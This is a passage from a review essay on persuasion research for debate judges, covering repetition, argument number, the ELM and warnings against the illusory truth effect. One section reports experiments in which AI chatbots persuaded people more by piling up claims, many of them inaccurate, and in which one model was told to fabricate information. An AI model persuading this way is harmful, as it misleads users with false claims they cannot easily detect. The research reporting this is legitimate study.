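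The effect of repetition depended on what participants first did with the statements. In one experiment, 186 people sorted statements by topic and later rated the statements' truthfulness on a seven-point scale. Repeated general opinions averaged 4.79, compared with 4.67 for new ones, and political opinions showed the same gain of 0.12 points. In another experiment, 185 people instead first classified each statement as a fact or an opinion. Repetition still raised belief in factual statements but made no reliable difference to either kind of opinion.

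Riesthuis and Woods also analyzed just the general opinions that participants had correctly classified, and found that repetition appeared to lower belief in them. This comparison is less convincing because the repeated statements included only those the participant had called opinions, while the new ones were unsorted and probably included some the participant would have called facts. If people find apparent facts more believable than apparent opinions, the repeated statements would seem less believable even if repetition had no effect.

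The difference between sorting by topic and sorting into facts and opinions is better evidence, although it comes from separate experiments with different participants. It suggests that a judge may be less affected by hearing a claim again if they note that it is the debater's opinion.

### Why ease might feel like truth

The most common explanation of these results is the processing fluency account. Reading a statement leaves a trace in memory, which makes the statement easier to read and understand the next time. People notice this ease only vaguely and do not ask where it came from. They have learned from experience that true statements tend to be easier to process than false ones, partly because there is usually one true version of a fact, which many people repeat, and many false ones. So when a statement is easy to process, they take it to be true. Their mistake is to do this even when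 the statement is easy only because an experimenter or debater has repeated it.

If this view is right, ease should raise belief even without repetition. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which people rated statements as truer when the font was easy to read or the speech easy to understand. Teaching people that ease is a sign of falsehood should also reverse the effect, and Ye and colleagues cite an experiment in which it did. Both findings support the idea that people interpret the feeling of ease rather than believing whatever they have read before.

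The account explains the effect of delay less well. It correctly predicts that the effect of repetition will shrink as memory fades. But many of its supporters also expect people to discount how easy a repeated statement is to read when the reason is obvious. Repetition is most obvious immediately after the first reading, yet Henderson and colleagues found the largest effect then. Their results also count against the idea that people believe repeated statements because they have forgotten where they first saw them, since forgetting should make the effect grow over time.

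In a newer explanation, Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory, the words in a statement refer to things people have in memory, some of which are already connected. Riesthuis and Woods illustrate this with the claim that the Pan-American Highway is the longest road in the world. Most people already connect the highway with roads, but they may not connect it with being the longest in the world. Reading the claim creates or strengthens that connection. When people read it again, the parts fit together better, and they take this coherence as a sign of truth. The statement also becomes easier to process, but in this theory that ease results from the coherence.

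The referential theory is therefore more specific about which repetitions should work. Rewording a claim should help as long as the meaning stays the same, but repeating the same words with a different connection between them should not. A debater who says that exams raise grades, and later that grades raise the number of exams, has repeated the words without strengthening either claim. Ye and colleagues cite work by Udry and Barber that supports the condition that the meaning must stay the same. This work counts against the idea that familiar words are enough, but supporters of the fluency account can reply that repetition can make meanings easier to process, as well as words.

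The theories also differ in how they explain the effect of cues that a statement is false. In the fluency account, people can remember that a statement was false and disregard how easily they process it. In the referential theory, a statement that people take as false may create connections that inhibit one another, so reading it again makes it less believable. Either could explain why repetition lowered belief in statements that experimenters had marked as false. Ye and colleagues warn that their averages do not test one theory against the other, because experimenters rarely varied the features on which the theories disagree.

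### Timing the decision

Truth ratings show what people decided, but the time they took can help to show how they decided. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, analysed both with a diffusion model. This treats a decision as a running total that moves up and down until it reaches an upper limit, at which the person answers "true", or a lower one, at which the person answers "false". In each short interval Δt,

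change in the total = v × Δt + random noise.

The drift rate, v, is how fast the total tends to move towards one of the answers. A starting point closer to one limit represents a bias towards the answer at that limit. Nondecision time is the time taken by everything else, such as reading the words and pressing a key.

Repetition could affect any of these, and each change would alter response times differently. Faster reading shortens all response times by about the same amount. A biased starting point mainly affects quick answers, because the total has less distance to cover before it reaches the favoured limit. A change in the drift rate also affects slow answers, because drift continues throughout the decision.

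In an experiment with 75 people, Stump and colleagues found that repetition shortened nondecision time, biased people towards answering "true" and increased the drift rate. The effects were weaker after a week than after ten minutes, which fits Henderson and colleagues' results. Stump and colleagues interpret the shorter nondecision time as a sign that people recognise the words faster, and the higher drift rate as a sign that they grasp the meaning more easily.

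A second experiment, with 81 people, separated reading from deciding. Participants read either a question they had seen before or a new one, then judged whether a one-word answer was correct. They read the repeated questions faster. When the analysis covered only the time after the answer appeared, repetition no longer affected the drift rate, but the bias towards "true" remained. The effect on the drift rate returned when the analysis included the time spent reading the question, so people may have begun weighing the question before they saw the answer.

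This adds detail to the fluency account by suggesting that there is more than one kind of ease, each acting at a different point in the decision. It does less to decide between the fluency and referential accounts, because a higher drift rate might come from easier processing or from a more coherent set of connections, and the model cannot separate these two causes. The bias is perhaps the most worrying result for a judge, since someone who already leans towards "true" needs less support from the content to accept a claim.

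### Repeating a whole message

A debater may also repeat an entire case, including its reasons and conclusion. People can form an opinion of the case by thinking about it, and they can get tired of it. *Effects of Message Repetition and Position on Cognitive Response, Recall, and Persuasion* (Cacioppo and Petty, 1979) centers on both possibilities.

In one of their two experiments, people heard a persuasive message once, three times or five times in succession, or not at all. They then rated their agreement and wrote down the arguments they remembered. In the other experiment, everyone heard the message at least once and also listed their thoughts. *What Happens When Messages Are Repeated?*, a short summary of that experiment, reports that 193 students listened over headphones to a well-argued case for spending more on their university. Some heard that the extra spending would not raise tuition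 fees, and others that it would cost them $70 a quarter. They rated their agreement on a 15-point scale and had three minutes to list their thoughts.

Students agreed more with the proposal after three hearings than after one or five, whether or not it included higher fees. The experiments did not test two or four hearings, so the best number could have been either of those. The number of arguments students recalled was almost unrelated to their agreement, so learning more of the arguments does not explain why agreement rose.

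The students' thoughts followed the rise and fall in agreement more closely. Objections became less common with moderate repetition and then more common again, while unrelated thoughts increased throughout. Cacioppo and Petty explain this in two stages. At first, each repetition gives people another chance to think about the arguments and see their merits, which is hard to do in one hearing. Once there is nothing new to think about, listeners become bored or resent the pressure to agree, and they look for objections or let their minds wander. The listed thoughts fit this account, but they do not show whether the objections lowered agreement or whether students came to dislike the message first and then wrote down reasons.

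The decline came early compared with the trivia experiments, where belief had still not fallen after 27 exposures. Hearing the same speech five times in a row is more tedious than encountering one sentence among many others, and the speech was plainly meant to persuade. Students also rated their agreement with a proposal rather than the truth of a statement. They may have found the speaker's claims more familiar, and even more believable, while becoming less willing to support him. The turning point also varies across other kinds of repetition. Reviews that Hassan and Barber summarise put it at about 10 exposures for attitudes to advertisements and about 62 for the liking of simple, unfamiliar things.

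The first stage also depends on the arguments being good. If repetition helps people think, hearing weak arguments again should make their faults more obvious. Later experiments on this had conflicting results. In 1989 Cacioppo and Petty found that repetition made people more sensitive to the difference between strong and weak arguments. In 2001 Garcia-Marques and Mackie, who used a message against government controls on acid rain, found that people processed a repeated message less carefully, as if its familiarity made close attention seem unnecessary.

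Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004) tried to reconcile these results in *The effects of personal relevance and repetition on persuasive processing*. They varied repetition and how much the topic mattered to the listener. Repetition increased the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones when the topic mattered a great deal, and reduced it when the topic mattered little. Repeating a poor argument for the exam might therefore help a debater whose judge has little interest in the outcome, but it would give an involved judge another chance to notice its flaws.

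## Does the effect of argument number hold up?

Ye and colleagues drew on 182 studies of repetition, but far fewer experiments have varied the number of arguments. The claim that a longer list of arguments persuades inattentive people regardless of their quality rests mainly on two experiments that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1984. Other researchers have obtained different results.

### Six arguments or two

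In Chaiken's 1980 experiment, the number of arguments had a significant effect only on the involved students, although counting arguments should have influenced the others most. This conflict looks less severe in the averages, which measure how far students moved towards the speaker's position on a 15-point scale, compared with students who had not read that message.

| Involvement | Likable speaker, two arguments | Likable speaker, six arguments | Unlikable speaker, two arguments | Unlikable speaker, six arguments |
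|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.20 | 2.79 | 0.48 | 3.28 |
| Low | 1.98 | 3.16 | 0.95 | 1.41 |

The four extra arguments added about 1.7 points on average among the involved students and 0.8 among the others. Chaiken did not find a significant difference between these gains (*p* = .24). The less involved students may therefore have responded to number too, but too weakly for an experiment with 20 to 26 people per cell to detect. Most of the gain among the involved students came from the unlikable speaker, who persuaded them very little with two arguments. When the speaker was likable, extra arguments helped more among the less involved students, but with groups this small that could easily be chance.

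Other measures suggest that the involved students were weighing the content. The correlation between how many arguments students remembered and how much they changed their opinions was .26 among the involved students and .06 among the less involved. But Chaiken drew the two arguments in the short message at random from the six in the long one, so her experiment cannot show what six weak arguments would have done.

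### Nine arguments and no effect

*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, published in *Psychological Reports* in 1987, came closer to repeating the 1984 design. It compared three arguments with nine at two levels of involvement. The experimenters created high involvement by letting students vote on the questions in their own final examination, a more immediate stake than a policy that might begin next year. The students reported different levels of involvement, but neither involvement nor the number of arguments affected any other measure, and the two did not interact.

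The study suggests that mentioning a final examination may have made everyone read carefully. The arguments were also of moderate quality, so a careful reader of nine might think of about as many objections as points in favour, and end up no more persuaded than after three. If so, the result is consistent with the ELM but does not support it, because the experiment had no inattentive readers on whom to test the model's prediction.

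### Comparing the experiments

The table compares these results with those from 1984 and from Obermaier and Koch's 2024 experiments, which added weak or moderate arguments to a strong one.

| Experiment | Topic | Number of arguments | Quality | Involvement | Effect of the longer message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaiken, 1980 | Less sleep, or a trimester system | 2 or 6 | Not varied | High | More agreement |
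| | | | | Low | No reliable difference |
| Petty and Cacioppo, 1984 | Comprehensive exams | 3 or 9 | All strong | High and low | More agreement |
| | | | All weak | Low | More agreement |
| | | | All weak | High | Less agreement |
| Petty and Cacioppo, 1984 | Tuition rise | 3 or 6 | Weak added to strong | Low | More agreement |
| | | | | High | No clear difference |
| *Psychological Reports*, 1987 | Apparently final exam questions | 3 or 9 | Moderate | High and low | No reliable difference |
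| Obermaier and Koch, 2024 | Four public proposals | 1, or 4 to 5 | Weak added to strong | Low | Less support in three experiments, more in one |
| | Health checks | 1 or 4 | Moderate added to strong | Low | More support |

The clearest conflict is between the 1984 tuition experiment and the 2024 experiments. In both, people with little at stake read weak arguments alongside strong ones. Adding the weak arguments raised agreement in 1984 but mostly lowered support in 2024.

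The 2024 arguments may have been weaker, which could explain the health-check result but probably not the whole conflict. The comparison is crude because the ratings use different scales, and the available ones are for the exam arguments rather than the tuition ones. Listeners in 1981 rated the weak exam arguments at 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 11, about 35 per cent of the way up. The weakest health-check arguments scored below 2 out of 5, less than 25 per cent of the way up, and they reduced support. But the weak railway arguments were between about 38 and 55 per cent of the way up, and they seemed to reduce support as well.

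The number of arguments may also have been less noticeable in 2024. Nine arguments for an exam look like a lot, but four in a short social media post may not, even though going from one to four is a proportionally larger increase than going from three to nine. Readers who don't notice that there are many arguments can't use the number as a cue. An experimenter could check this by asking readers to estimate how many arguments they saw.

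Even when people notice the number of arguments, other cues can weaken its effect. In their 1984 paper, quoted by Stiff (1985) in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Petty and Cacioppo expect unmotivated people to favour more arguments if "no other salient cues are available". Chaiken's readers had a very salient cue, the administrator's likability, which could explain why the number of arguments had no reliable effect on the less involved readers. The condition also narrows the original claim considerably, since a judge in a real debate can usually see which speaker is more confident, likable or expert.

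Finally, "low involvement" meant something different in each experiment. It could mean that the exam was ten years away, that the student expected to discuss another topic, or that few people care about the tiles in a swimming pool. People who do not care about a topic may still read a short post carefully, because it takes little effort. If Obermaier and Koch's participants did so, they would have noticed the weak arguments and reacted as the ELM expects of attentive readers. The experiments would then agree, but nobody tested whether these participants read carefully.

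### Wider tests of the model

There is more evidence for the ELM as a whole than there is on the effect of argument number. Stiff's dissertation, which he developed into a 1986 article, combined 31 results from 19 publications on what he called supporting information. The table gives the average correlation, *r*, between the amount of supporting information and agreement, with the equivalent *d* for two groups of equal size.

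| Involvement | Results | *r* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | .12 | 0.24 |
| Moderate | 14 | .18 | 0.37 |
| High | 11 | .30 | 0.63 |

Supporting information persuaded involved people most. That would be surprising if longer messages worked mainly by impressing people who were not paying attention. However, Stiff's category of supporting information was very broad. Some experiments added arguments, while others added evidence, specific figures or analogies, or replaced weak arguments with strong ones. If involved people respond to quality and uninvolved people to number, combining these experiments would hide the difference.

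The involvement categories are also uncertain. Few of the original researchers had varied involvement, so five doctoral students estimated it from each study's topic and date. Stiff overrode their ratings for the simulated jury experiments by Calder and colleagues and put those experiments in the high category because he thought the task itself was involving. This was reasonable, but it moved some of the clearest evidence for an effect of argument number into the group with the largest average.

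Stiff also criticised the ELM, which he read as saying that people must choose between examining the arguments and relying on cues. Psychologists had shown that people can process two kinds of information at once. He preferred Daniel Kahneman's theory of attention, in which mental capacity expands with the demands of a task, up to a limit. People with little involvement would then use a little of everything, moderately involved people would use both arguments and cues, and highly involved people would have capacity only for the arguments. As this predicts, source credibility mattered most at moderate involvement. If the number of arguments works as a cue, it should also matter most there, but most experiments have compared only high and low involvement.

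Petty and colleagues replied in 1987. The ELM's continuum already allows people to respond to arguments and cues together, so the model does not require the strict choice between them that Stiff attributed to it. His finding about moderate involvement is still awkward for the ELM because, under the model, cues should matter less as scrutiny increases.

In 1983, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris reported that people who enjoy thinking respond more than others to the quality of arguments. Ebersole and colleagues did not find this pattern in Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that repeated well-known psychology experiments at about twenty universities. In 2017, Luttrell, Petty and Xu blamed the project's procedure and found the pattern with a revised one. Ebersole and colleagues responded that testing a proposed explanation in this way was good science. These studies tested the quality of arguments rather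 than their number, but they suggest that whether the ELM's predictions hold can depend on details of procedure that a debate judge could not control.

### Is the prediction true by definition?

O'Keefe makes the more basic objection that the reasoning is circular. Pretests define strong arguments by the thoughts they provoke, so if such arguments fail to persuade careful readers, researchers can always conclude that the arguments weren't strong or that the readers weren't thinking carefully. In a passage that *A Normative And Empirical Approach* quotes, he compares the finding that strong arguments persuade careful readers to a report that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried".

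The objection is fair for involved readers, since the pretest almost guarantees what they will think. But the pretest does not imply that nine weak arguments will persuade uninvolved readers more than three would, and the result could have gone the other way. Researchers can also use the pretested arguments to gauge how much people are thinking. If a change in circumstances widens the gap between reactions to strong and weak arguments, people are probably thinking more. This use does not require a theory of what makes an argument good.

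The 2002 study tested whether careful readers notice bad reasoning. Sixty Dutch students read about three advantages of an oral exam for graduates. The strong and weak versions promised equally desirable results, but the evidence in the weak ones was flawed. For example, the weak version said that grades had risen at a university after it introduced the exam, but also that the university had replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. Strong and weak versions produced similar attitudes, even among students who expected to take the exam. Of the 302 thoughts that students listed, only two mentioned the flaws.

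Each version had only 15 readers, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The involvement manipulation was also weak, reaching significance only in a one-tailed test (two-tailed *p* of about .07). Still, two comments out of 302 is very few for flaws that the experimenters had tried to make visible. A judge can apparently think about whether higher grades would be welcome without asking whether the exam caused them. If so, adding poorly supported arguments that promise something attractive may be safer for a debater than the 1984 results suggest.

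### How much any choice of message matters

In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed meta-analyses of 30 choices that a persuader might make, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. The meta-analyses covered 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The median of the average effects was an *r* of about 0.10, equivalent to a *d* of 0.20.

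They also calculated prediction intervals, the ranges in which 95 per cent of results from similar future studies should fall. For 28 of the 30 choices, this range included both positive and negative effects. Even a choice that usually makes a message more persuasive could therefore make it less persuasive in the next study. Taking one or two further conditions into account, such as the audience's involvement, did not make the effects much larger or more consistent.

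| Choice | Results | Average *r* | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence instead of less | 31 | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 |
| Strong arguments instead of weak | 13 | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 |
| A story instead of another format | 34 | 0.067 | −0.107 to 0.237 |

The amount of evidence is one of the two exceptions, and its average effect is the second largest of the 30. These are Stiff's data, so his broad category is a problem here too. He also included only published studies, which may exaggerate the effect. Still, the data suggest that saying more in support of a position usually helps, and more dependably than most other choices.

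The figures for argument strength come from Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of the ELM's predictions about argument quality. The average is above zero, but the interval includes studies in which weak arguments would do better. The ELM predicts some of that variation, because argument quality should matter little to people who are not thinking about the arguments. An average over all participants cannot test that prediction.

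The experiments in the table of results on number are so small that some would probably disagree by chance even if they all measured the same effect. An experiment needs 780 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of *r* = 0.10, and even more to test whether such an effect differs between involved and uninvolved people. The median study in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review had 161.

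### Chatbots that make more claims

Recent experiments with AI chatbots have much larger samples. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Chatbots running on 19 language models tried to persuade people to adopt positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A chatbot's effect is the difference in average agreement, in points, between the people it tried to persuade and a control group.

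The experimenters randomly assigned each persuasive chatbot one of eight instructions. One was to emphasise facts and evidence, and others were to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving people by 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic one.

OpenAI's GPT-4o counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (*r* = .87). Instructions that led to more claims also tended to be more persuasive. On average, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

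However, Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the instructions, the models and some of the training, and only measured the number of claims. An instruction to use facts may also lead a chatbot to choose more relevant facts, write longer messages or sound more knowledgeable, any of which could make it more persuasive.

Results from one training method suggest that the number of claims did not fully explain the chatbot's persuasiveness. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and used the one predicted to be most persuasive. For the openly available models in the second experiment, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points of that increase.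 The reward model must have selected for something besides the number of claims, perhaps better claims or replies better suited to what the person had just written.

More persuasive chatbots were often less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate according to an automated check that the researchers had compared with human fact-checking. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Selecting replies with the reward model also lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction and training would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across all conditions.

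False claims do not seem to explain the greater persuasion. When the experimenters told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones were especially effective. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims, although the experiments cannot rule out other explanations.

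In the ELM, an argument's quality depends on how favourable the thoughts it provokes are, not on whether it is accurate. An invented statistic can provoke very favourable thoughts, as in Petty and Cacioppo's own strong arguments. People who accept a false but impressive figure may be thinking carefully about what it would imply if it were true. So even if a larger number of inaccurate arguments is more persuasive, it doesn't follow that number persuades people regardless of quality.

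### Limiting how much a chatbot can say

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) limited how much and how quickly some chatbots could write. Chatbots without these limits wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost at once. The limited chatbots had to match the pace of elite human debaters, with about 55 words per message and a delay of about 92 seconds. The limits cut the average number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12 and reduced the persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The limited chatbots were no more persuasive than debaters who had spent eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them.

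This is better evidence of cause because the experimenters assigned the limit at random. But the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together. In a separate analysis that included both words and claims, persuasion was more closely related to the number of claims than to the number of words. That makes length alone a less likely explanation, but a proper test would vary the number of claims while holding length and speed constant.

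Later claims also seem to add less than earlier ones. At the 2025 rate of 0.30 points per claim, 25 fewer claims should have reduced persuasion by about 7.5 points, but the drop was only 4.2. The 2026 analysis instead related persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 6 to 12 claims would increase persuasion as much as going from 12 to 24. This relationship closely fit the average results for 13 groups of human and AI persuaders (*R*² = .89), but the groups also differed in many other ways.

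Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that suits a particular person, or people may treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The researchers cannot determine from their data which of these explain the effect. The second possibility is hard to detect in the older experiments, which gave everyone the same arguments and compared averages. If one person cares about grades and another about salaries, nine arguments could win over both, even if each person is persuaded by only one and ignores the other eight.

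Some results bear on whether people were responding only to the number of arguments. The limit on the AI lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale, roughly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was. People evidently felt they were getting information, although someone impressed by quantity alone might give the same ratings. They were poor at judging whether the information was true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought that persuader had lied or made things up (*r* = .05).

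The AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points at the 25th percentile of knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th). This resembles Wood and colleagues' finding that longer messages worked best on students who knew little about the topic. But people who know less also have more to learn when given many facts, so the result does not show that they were using a shortcut.

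The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. If the AI had been more persuasive mainly because people noticed how much it said, the ELM would predict that its effect would fade faster than the human persuaders' effect. The results showed no sign of this, although the human estimate is too imprecise for a close comparison.

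## Does careful judging protect against number and repetition?

Most people in these experiments had little to lose by believing a weak argument or a false claim. A debate judge usually has more at stake, but taking the task seriously may not be enough protection. In the ELM, close scrutiny requires ability as well as motivation, and trying harder doesn't give a judge more time or more knowledge about universities.

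### Distraction and ability

The 1984 experiments on argument number changed how much students wanted to think, whereas *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976) changed how much they were able to. Students listened to a recorded message about tuition fees while watching a screen and noting where an X flashed. The more often it flashed, the less attention they could give to the message. Some heard arguments that were easy to object to, and others heard ones that were hard to object to.

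Distraction made the weak message more persuasive and the strong one less so. Distracted students listed fewer objections to the weak arguments and fewer thoughts in favour of the strong ones, which suggests why. The strong message's loss of persuasiveness counts against a rival theory that people who put up with a distraction justify their effort by agreeing with what they heard. If that were so, distraction should have made both messages more persuasive.

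Distraction therefore narrows the gap between how persuasive good and bad arguments are, which helps whoever has the worse ones. But in later experiments, distracted people who had more time to think about the message responded to the strength of its arguments as undistracted people did.

### Can a flood of claims act as a distraction?

A debater might produce the same effect by adding arguments. A judge with twenty minutes can spend almost seven on each of three arguments, but less than two on each of twelve. With less time for each argument, the judge may miss the objections to weak arguments and the merits of strong ones, just as the distracted students did. Adding arguments would then help a debater with a poor case both by making the case look well supported and by making its faults harder to find.

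This is a reasonable inference, but the comparison with distraction is imperfect. The flashing Xs interfered with every argument, whereas a judge who faces twelve arguments can ignore eight and think carefully about the other four. The judge would assess those four as well as ever, but would have difficulty deciding what to conclude about the eight ignored arguments.

A direct test of whether many arguments reduce people's ability to judge them would give everyone the same few arguments, either strong or weak, and the same limited time, but give some people many additional arguments too. If the additional arguments reduce this ability, the difference in persuasion between the strong and weak versions should shrink as their number grows. No experiment on argument number appears to have tested this. In the 1984 study, students who were involved in the issue objected more to nine weak arguments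 than to three, so nine were evidently not too many for them to judge. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited how much their chatbots wrote, the chatbots persuaded people less, but the study did not compare strong arguments with weak ones, so it does not show whether the longer messages had interfered with people's judgment.

### Knowing the facts

Knowledge is another part of ability, but repetition can increase belief in a falsehood even when it contradicts a well-known fact. Someone who knows that the cheetah is the fastest land animal can judge a claim that the leopard is fastest without relying on how familiar it feels. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), however, Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh found that repetition increased belief both in statements that contradicted well-known facts and in the obscure trivia usually tested.

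Fazio and colleagues then compared two accounts of how people decide. In one, people consult their knowledge first and rely on ease only if they can't remember the answer. In the other, ease comes first, and people search their memory only if the statement does not feel easy. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant fact, F the probability that ease leads to the answer "true", and G the probability of guessing "true" when neither helps. The probability of calling a false statement true is then

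- knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
- ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G.

Suppose that people guess "true" half the time, and that repetition raises F from 0 to 0.2. For a fact nobody knows, K is 0, and "true" answers rise from 50 to 60 per cent under both accounts. For a fact that people retrieve 90 per cent of the time, "true" answers rise from 5 to 6 per cent if knowledge comes first, but from 5 to 24 per cent if ease comes first.

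*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) questions an earlier comparison in which the ease-first account fitted the 2015 data better than the knowledge-first account. The original version of the knowledge-first account had more unknown quantities than the data could determine. It also assumed that people reject a falsehood as easily as they confirm a truth, although recognising a falsehood takes the extra step of noticing that it conflicts with what they remember. Once these problems were corrected, the two accounts explained the earlier data about equally well. Two new experiments with 324 people, designed to distinguish between the accounts, favoured the knowledge-first account.

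Knowledge is still not a complete defence, because K depends on whether people retrieve a fact as well as whether they have learned it. People may be able to name the cheetah as the fastest land animal when asked, yet not think of it while reading a claim about leopards. Repetition can then still influence them. Older adults seem to retrieve such facts without prompting. *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which repeating the claim about leopards did not sway them.

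A firm opinion on the wider subject protects even less. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that people can find a repeated claim more believable even when it conflicts with a position they support. A judge's long opposition to comprehensive exams may not cancel the effect of hearing three times that exams raise grades.

### Judging a claim when it first appears

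If people often fail to use what they know, prompting them to use it might weaken the effect of repetition. Brashier and colleagues asked some participants to rate how interesting each statement was when they first read it, and others to rate how true it was. Everyone later rated the truth of those statements and new ones. In the first experiment, with 103 online participants, the falsehoods studied all contradicted facts that most people know. Among participants who had first rated interest, repeated falsehoods scored 2.85 for truth on a six-point scale, compared with 2.69 for new ones. Among those who had first rated truth, the scores were 2.69 and 2.74, so repetition did not make the falsehoods seem truer.

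Participants spent about a second and a half longer on each statement when they rated its truth, so the extra thinking time may have helped them. They may also have become more sceptical of everything. Under either explanation, obscure falsehoods should have lost their advantage too. Two later experiments ended with a multiple-choice test of which facts each student knew. The table gives the average truth ratings of falsehoods, on the same scale.

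| First task | Correct fact | Rated at once (68 students): new | Rated at once: repeated | After two days (89 students): new | After two days: repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | Known | 2.66 | 2.95 | 2.67 | 2.87 |
| Rate interest | Unknown | 3.93 | 4.07 | 3.96 | 4.10 |
| Rate truth | Known | 2.44 | 2.32 | 2.61 | 2.52 |
| Rate truth | Unknown | 3.87 | 4.02 | 3.91 | 4.08 |

Rating truth first removed the effect of repetition only for students who knew the correct fact, and this protection lasted at least two days. It made almost no difference for students who did not know the fact. For example, students who never learned that Arthur was the twenty-first US president cannot work out that it was not Garfield, however long they think.

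Other researchers have found wider protection. In *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* (2020), Calvillo and Smelter report two experiments with 575 people, in which repetition had a smaller effect for news headlines when people first rated their accuracy. For *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell and colleagues used claims about products from invented brands, so nobody could have known whether the claims were true. Even so, when 519 people judged the truth of the claims on first reading, they later rated repeated and new claims about equally.

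The difference may arise because people can assess some claims without knowing the facts. Readers can judge how plausible it is that a supplement reduces tiredness without knowing the brand, but they have little to reason about when given the name of a president. Bell and colleagues suggest that people store their first verdict along with the claim, and sometimes remember it when they see the claim again. But remembered verdicts should also have helped Brashier and colleagues' students with facts they did not know, because the students had judged those too. It is therefore unclear how much an early judgment protects people who do not know the subject.

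If the protection depends on remembering a verdict, it should fade. Bell and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder in which the effect of repetition returned after one week, even though people had judged the truth of the statements at first reading. Brashier and colleagues' experiments show protection after delays of up to two days, but a week may be too long. The protection should therefore last through an afternoon's debate, but it may fade during a month-long trial.

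### Knowing that the source is biased

Another of Bell and colleagues' experiments suggests that judges still need to reach early verdicts, even though they know debaters are trying to win. Its 527 participants only read the product claims at first. Prominent labels marked some claims as advertising and others as summaries of scientific studies, while the rest had no label. For half the participants, 60 per cent of the claims were advertising and 20 per cent came from studies. These shares were reversed for the other half.

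Repetition raised belief by about the same amount in both groups. People who had read mostly advertising had good reason to distrust familiarity, but did not. The label on a claim also made no statistically reliable difference to how much people later believed it. In the experiment where participants judged truth at first reading, however, advertising claims ended up with slightly lower ratings than other repeated claims. People apparently used the source somewhat when they had to judge a claim, but little or not at all when they only read it.

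### Warnings before and after

Warnings about falsehoods are more direct than labels. In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) varied when people received a warning. Participants read 36 trivia claims and later rated those claims and 36 new ones. They were typically warned, correctly, that half the claims were false. The table shows the percentage of claims that people rated as more true than false.

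| Experiment | Delay | Warning | New claims | Repeated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (220 students) | 3 to 6 days | None | 51% | 70% |
| | | Before reading | 51% | 60% |
| 2 (282 online workers) | 20 minutes | None | 48% | 78% |
| | | Before rating only | 46% | 80% |
| | | Before reading and before rating | 53% | 65% |
| 3 (404 online workers) | 20 minutes | Before rating only | 49% | 76% |
| | | Before reading and before rating | 50% | 61% |

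Warning people before they read the claims reduced the effect of repetition by at least half, and the benefit lasted at least three to six days. The same warning had no effect when people received it only before the final ratings. By then they had already read the claims without suspicion, and being asked to rate the claims' truth had already given them reason to think some might be false. Jalbert and colleagues report that in an earlier study, a late warning helped when it included a detailed explanation of the illusory truth effect and advice on how to resist it.

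Ye and colleagues found no reliable benefit from early warnings in a pooled comparison, but Jalbert and colleagues' evidence on this is more convincing because they assigned warnings at random within each experiment.

However, the warned participants were no better at telling true claims from false ones. They believed fewer repeated claims of both kinds. This is still an improvement, because repetition had made both kinds more believable without giving any reason to believe them. But a warned judge may reject a sound claim about grades that an unwarned judge would have accepted, and neither will have learned whether the exam raises grades.

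### Paying people to be right

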